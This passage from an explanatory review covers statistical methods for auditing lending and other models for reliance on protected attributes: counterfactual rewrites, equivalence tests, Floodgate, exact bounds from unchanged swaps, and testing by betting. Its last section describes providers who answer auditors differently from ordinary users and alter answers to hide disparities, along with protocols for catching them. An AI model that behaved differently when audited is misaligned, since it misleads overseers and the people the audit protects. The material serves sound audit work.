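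Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, reduce this error in studies of reward models by rewriting each text twice and comparing the two rewrites. They demonstrate the problem by testing whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its score, which it should not. They added typing errors to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the errors without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the rewrite to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

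The method works exactly under two assumptions. One is that the side effects of rewriting have the same distribution in both directions. The other is that the score is a sum, g(W) + h(S), where W is the attribute and S stands for everything that rewriting may alter by accident. For texts that originally have the attribute,

original − rewrite averages g(1) − g(0) + [average h before rewriting − average h after rewriting]

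second rewrite − first rewrite averages g(1) − g(0)

The accidental part cancels in the second line because both texts have been through the rewriting model. In the experiment, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero no matter how many typing errors the researchers added, while the estimate from one rewrite got steadily worse. On real reward models, Reber and colleagues found that a simple comparison of long and short answers greatly overstated how much the models reward length.

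The first assumption is doubtful for protected attributes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which uses a language model to add demographic signals to résumés, warns that the model could introduce stereotypes. If the model makes a letter warmer when rewriting it for a woman and more decisive when rewriting it for a man, the side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite and do not cancel. Keita and colleagues' results suggest that such wording alone can raise a salary estimate. Fixed rules that swap only names, titles and pronouns avoid this problem, but they leave in place anything else in the text that conveys the attribute.

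## What a finding of "no evidence of reliance" supports

Passing one of these tests does not prove that a model doesn't use the attribute, though a company may present the result that way. The 5% limit on false positives applies only when the null hypothesis is true, so it doesn't limit how often the test fails to detect reliance when the model does rely on the attribute. A weak statistic, a small sample or a near-perfect proxy can each cause this failure.

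Suppose that 20 of 100 lenders use the attribute, and that the auditor's test detects this use 40% of the time, as the weaker of the two statistics did for Model D. The test clears 12 of those 20 lenders, along with about 76 of the other 80. About 14% of the cleared lenders therefore use the attribute, compared with 20% of lenders before testing. With 95% power, the share would fall to about 1.3%.

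The choice of null hypothesis also determines who bears the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the burden falls on the auditor when the null is compliance and on the company when the null is non-compliance. It adds that New York City's law on bias audits, Local Law 144, calls for statistical significance without specifying the null hypothesis.

### Effect sizes and equivalence tests

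To support a clearance, an auditor needs an upper limit on how much the attribute matters. One usable measure is the average absolute change in the model's output when the auditor redraws the feature:

effect size = average of |f(redrawn X_j, X_-j) − f(X_j, X_-j)|

For Model P, the effect size is zero. For Model D, a redraw changes the attribute for 18% of applicants and moves each of their scores by 0.2, so the effect size is 0.036. If the auditor swaps every applicant's attribute, the effect size is 0.2. With a perfect proxy, redrawing never changes the attribute, so the effect size is zero, even though swapping still gives 0.2. An upper limit on the effect size therefore means little unless auditors state how they chose the replacements.

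The absolute value prevents opposite effects in different postcodes from cancelling out. When outputs are random, the auditor should compare approval probabilities estimated from repeated runs instead of single decisions.

The null hypothesis of an *equivalence test* is that the effect is at least as large as a stated tolerance. For an average gap, the usual method is two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap above the tolerance and one to rule out an equally large gap in the other direction. At a 5% threshold, both tests reject when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerance.

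Suppose an auditor runs several audits of a lender, submitting each application under two names and tolerating a gap of up to 2 percentage points in approval rates. In each audit, 7.5% of the pairs get different decisions.

| Applications | Observed gap (points) | 90% interval | Ordinary test at 5% | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | −2.7 to 3.7 | Not significant | Inconclusive |
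| 1,000 | 0.5 | −0.9 to 1.9 | Not significant | Within tolerance |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Significant | Within tolerance |

The ordinary test gives the same result for the first two audits, although only the second rules out a gap of 2 points. In the third, it rejects because of a gap of one approval in a thousand. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) warns that such rejections are common in insurance, credit and mortgage audits, where samples are large enough to detect any nonzero disparity. It argues that the firm should have to show that its gap is within the tolerance, since the firm controls the system. If the interval is too wide to decide, the verdict should be "Insufficient Information" and not an implicit pass.

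The data can't determine the tolerance. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) note in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* that it depends on the legal, ethical or practical context. They provide separate procedures for certifying a violation, where avoiding false accusations matters most, and for screening, where catching violations matters most. If a law forbids any use of an attribute, the tolerance is zero and no finite sample of outputs can establish equivalence.

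Models close to the tolerance take many queries to judge. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) queried models one case at a time until the evidence favoured compliance or violation, up to 4,000 queries. For two models trained on the Adult census data, the gap between men's and women's approval rates was about 17 percentage points, against a tolerance of 5. Every audit found this violation, after about 200 queries on average. Among people with high incomes, the same models had gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, and audits of those gaps were inconclusive in 80% and 70% of 20 runs, respectively. None wrongly cleared either model, but the researchers do not claim exact error rates for their stopping rule.

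### Floodgate and the difficulty of an upper limit

Zhang and Janson (2020), in *Floodgate*, developed a way to calculate a confidence limit for a feature's importance from data alone. Let μ be the true average outcome given all the features. Their measure of importance, I, satisfies

I² = ½ × average of [μ(x₁, X_-j) − μ(x₂, X_-j)]²

where x₁ and x₂ are two independent draws of the feature given the others. With Model D's scores as the outcome, I² is ½ × 0.18 × 0.2² = 0.0036, so I is 0.06. It has the same units as the score.

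The auditor doesn't know μ, so floodgate uses any prediction m trained on separate data. For each case, the auditor calculates how far m is from its average over redraws of X_j, and how much m varies over those redraws. The method then estimates

average of [Y × (m − its average over redraws)] / √(average variance of m over redraws)

This ratio can't exceed I, and it equals I when m is correct. Subtracting a margin for sampling error gives a lower confidence limit. A poor prediction makes the limit too low but does not invalidate it.

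In the lender example, the auditor can use m = A, because rescaling m or adding a function of the postcode does not change the ratio. The numerator is 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018 and the denominator is √0.09 = 0.3, so the ratio is 0.06. With 200 applicants in the expected proportions, and scores centred within each postcode, the 95% lower limit is about 0.04, so the auditor can report that the attribute matters by at least that much.

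Floodgate's lower limit on a feature's importance can be zero even when the model relies on the feature, because a prediction that ignores the feature gives a limit of zero. Floodgate also requires the feature's distribution. Zhang and Janson show that an imperfect prediction leaves some slack to absorb errors in that distribution. The slack disappears when the true importance is zero, so those errors can still make a model that doesn't use the feature appear to rely on it.

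Upper limits on I² are much harder to obtain. Zhang and Janson study 95% upper limits that are valid in large samples whatever the relationship between features and outcome. They prove that, when the features are continuous, any such limit exceeds the true value by at least the noise variance at least 95% of the time. The noise variance is the average variance of the outcome among cases with identical features. Knowing the feature distribution does not help. If no two applicants have exactly the same income, the auditor can't distinguish chance from a very irregular dependence on income.

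Suppose a lender's inputs are continuous, and half of its applicants have a 0.7 chance of repaying while the rest have a 0.5 chance. The noise variance of repayment is then 0.23, more than sixty times Model D's I² of 0.0036. A valid upper limit could not exclude an effect as large as Model D's, or even a much larger one, unless the auditor assumed something about the outcome, such as that it changes smoothly with income.

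A deterministic model's score has no noise, so the theorem allows a tight upper limit on I². The auditor can predict the score from the other inputs alone, and the average squared error of that prediction is at least I². Predicting from the postcode gives an error of 0.0036 for Model D and zero for Model P. But if the model has hundreds of inputs, the auditor's prediction will be imperfect, and its errors will raise the limit even when the model ignores the attribute. An auditor with query access avoids this problem by running the model itself.

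### What 3,000 unchanged outputs prove

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 cases at random, swaps the attribute in each and reruns a deterministic model, and no output changes. If a swap changes the output in a fraction q of cases, the probability of this result is (1 − q)^3000. It falls to 5% when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

With 95% confidence, a swap changes the output in at most about 0.1% of cases from that distribution. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the average absolute change is also at most about 0.001. The auditor doesn't need to estimate the feature distribution or assume anything about how the model works.

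This is a one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the two-sided interval to bound how often a language model gives harmful answers. When its sample contained no harmful answers, the lower limit was zero, so the data were compatible with either a model that never gives harmful answers or one that rarely does.

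A model that uses the attribute in one case in 100,000 would pass the 3,000-swap audit 97% of the time, since (1 − 0.00001)^3000 is 0.97. Lowering the upper limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 unchanged swaps. For a lender that makes ten million decisions a year, a 0.1% limit means that up to 10,000 decisions a year could depend on the attribute. If one of the 3,000 outputs had changed, the audit would have proved functional dependence, and the upper limit would be about 0.16%.

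The limit applies only to the population the auditor sampled. A model might use the attribute only for borderline applicants, who could be rare in a random sample but make up most of the disputed decisions. The auditor can draw a separate sample of borderline cases and report a limit for them.

### Certified limits on group disparities

Some findings that clear a model concern how it treats groups rather than whether it uses an attribute. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) calculate confidence limits on the disparities for many groups at once, using only a model's predictions on cases outside its training data. A group's disparity is its average on some measure, such as the false positive rate, minus a target, such as the overall average.

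The method uses the *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the original cases with replacement. For each new sample, the auditor recalculates every group's disparity and records the largest deviation from the original estimates. The 95th percentile of these deviations gives a margin of error that holds for all the groups together. Averages for very small groups vary so much that these groups would dominate the maximum, so the method gives their deviations less weight, which makes their limits wider.

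In one simulated example with 4,000 cases, a model produced ranges that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. Cherian and Candès calculated lower limits on how often the ranges did so in 1,275 overlapping groups, each defined by an interval of the input. With 95% confidence, the ranges contained the true outcome at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2. These limits are useful, although the confidence level is exact only in large samples.

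Cherian and Candès also looked for groups that the COMPAS reoffending score disadvantages, using records on 6,781 people and 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. The method flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. They chose this weaker guarantee because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate of fairness.

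A certificate of this kind does not show that a model ignores the attribute, because group averages can be equal even when the attribute changes individual scores.

### Monitoring a model over time

Lenders retrain their models and their applicants change, so an auditor may want to test every month. If each test has a 5% false positive rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 tests is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Repeatedly testing a growing dataset causes a similar problem. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that the analyst must fix the sample size of an ordinary test in advance, so looking early and continuing if the result isn't significant invalidates the p-value.

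To keep the overall error rate below 5%, the auditor could use a stricter threshold for each successive test. If the threshold is halved each time, the tenth test requires a p-value below 0.00005. In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) found that repeated tests without a correction gave far too many false positives, while halving the threshold made detection slow.

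They recommend *testing by betting*. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis before seeing each result. For a paired name swap, let d be 1 if the lender approves only the application with the first name, −1 if it approves only the other, and 0 otherwise. Each application multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × d

where λ is the size of the bet, between −1 and 1. If the name has no effect, d averages zero and the stake isn't expected to grow, whatever betting strategy the auditor uses. *Ville's inequality* then states that the probability of the stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The auditor can therefore check after every application and reject as soon as the stake reaches 20, with a false positive rate of at most 5% over the whole period.

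Suppose the lender approves applicants at random using Model D's scores as probabilities, and the auditor sets λ at 0.4. Among 100 applications, about 35 are wins, which multiply the stake by 1.4, and 15 are losses, which multiply it by 0.6. The stake grows to about 61, and it typically reaches 20 after about 73 applications. A λ of 0.4 is the best fixed bet for this model, but a real auditor would have to learn a good bet from earlier results, so reaching 20 would take longer.

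The stake is an e-value at every point, but a small stake is not evidence for the null hypothesis. To show that the effect is small, the auditor must bet against the claim that it is large. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the auditor plays two games. The stake is multiplied by 1 + λ(0.02 − d) in one and by 1 + λ(0.02 + d) in the other, with λ positive. If both stakes reach 20, the auditor can conclude that the average gap is within the tolerance. When the name has no average effect and 7.5% of pairs get different decisions, reaching 20 in both games typically takes more than 1,100 applications.

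Chugg and colleagues show that the bets stay valid when the model or the population changes, as long as the null hypothesis is no gap at any time. The method can detect a lasting gap that opens later, but a temporary gap may close before the stake has grown enough to reject that hypothesis.

Every such guarantee also depends on its assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that a detector based on e-values raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tested, because the data violated the method's assumption. The paper recommends that anyone deploying such a detector also report how often it raises an alarm on clean data.

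### Betting with redrawn features

Reyero-Lobo and colleagues combine betting with the idea behind the holdout randomisation test. For each new case, they redraw the feature and compare a model's loss with the real and redrawn values. One of their bets multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (loss with the redrawn feature − loss with the real feature)

with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The method tests the label-level null. If that null is true and the redraws come from the correct distribution, the difference averages zero. The average difference also serves as an effect size for how much the feature helps the model to predict.

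In a comparison of several bets on data about HIV mutations and drug resistance, none rejected the null hypothesis for a mutation thought to have no effect, and all rejected it for one with a large effect. For a mutation with a small effect, most bets based on differences in loss rejected the null, but one based on the ratio of exponentiated losses did not. The researchers take the first result as a sign that the method tolerates errors in the feature distribution, but a result from a single irrelevant mutation is little evidence for that.

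Their theory gives a more precise account of those errors. The increase in the false positive rate over N cases is at most about

α × [exp(λ × sum of aₙbₙ) − 1]

Here aₙ is the error in the estimated feature distribution at case n, and bₙ measures how much the model still depends on the feature when it shouldn't. If the researchers keep retraining the model, both errors shrink and the sum can stay small, which is a form of double robustness.

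A deployed model under audit is fixed, so bₙ doesn't shrink. Suppose aₙbₙ stays at 0.001 and λ is 0.5. At a 5% threshold, the bound on the false positive rate is about 8% after 1,000 cases, but above 100% after 10,000. Continuous monitoring of a fixed model therefore needs an increasingly accurate feature distribution.

### When the audited model is not the one people face

Any result applies only to the version and population that the auditor tested. If the lender retrains its model a week after 3,000 swaps left the output unchanged, the 0.1% limit does not apply to the new version. Even a model that has not been retrained can respond to the attribute more often when the applicants change. An auditor can address both problems by recording the exact version, repeating the audit after each update and sampling from current applicants.

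A provider might also answer auditors differently from ordinary users. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, shows that if the provider runs the only interface the auditor can use, a compliant result certifies that interface and not the service people use. Sending more queries to the same interface does not solve this.

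One proposed check compares a company's answers with a second source that the company doesn't control, such as the answers ordinary users receive. The two sources need not match perfectly, but the auditor must estimate, without the company's help, how often they would disagree if the company were honest. In an experiment on the Adult data, with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, the method detected manipulation 70% of the time, so a comparison that finds no manipulation could still be wrong.

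Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, address cases where the provider knows it is being audited. They calculate that altering two answers in a balanced audit of 400 can hide a disparity of one percentage point. In their protocol, the provider must commit to answers for a much larger set of cases, and cryptography hides which ones the auditor uses. The auditor also includes some cases whose genuine answers it already knows.

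In their calculations, this roughly doubled the chance of detecting manipulation in most settings. With 50 known cases, the chance rose from 68% to 90% in the best setting, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% in the worst, where one group was very small. These figures are for a dishonest provider that removes the entire disparity to be safe, although hiding half would meet the tolerance. A provider willing to risk failing the audit could alter fewer answers and be harder to catch. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can still manipulate its answers across the whole set, and that passing may mean little for users if the set doesn't represent them.
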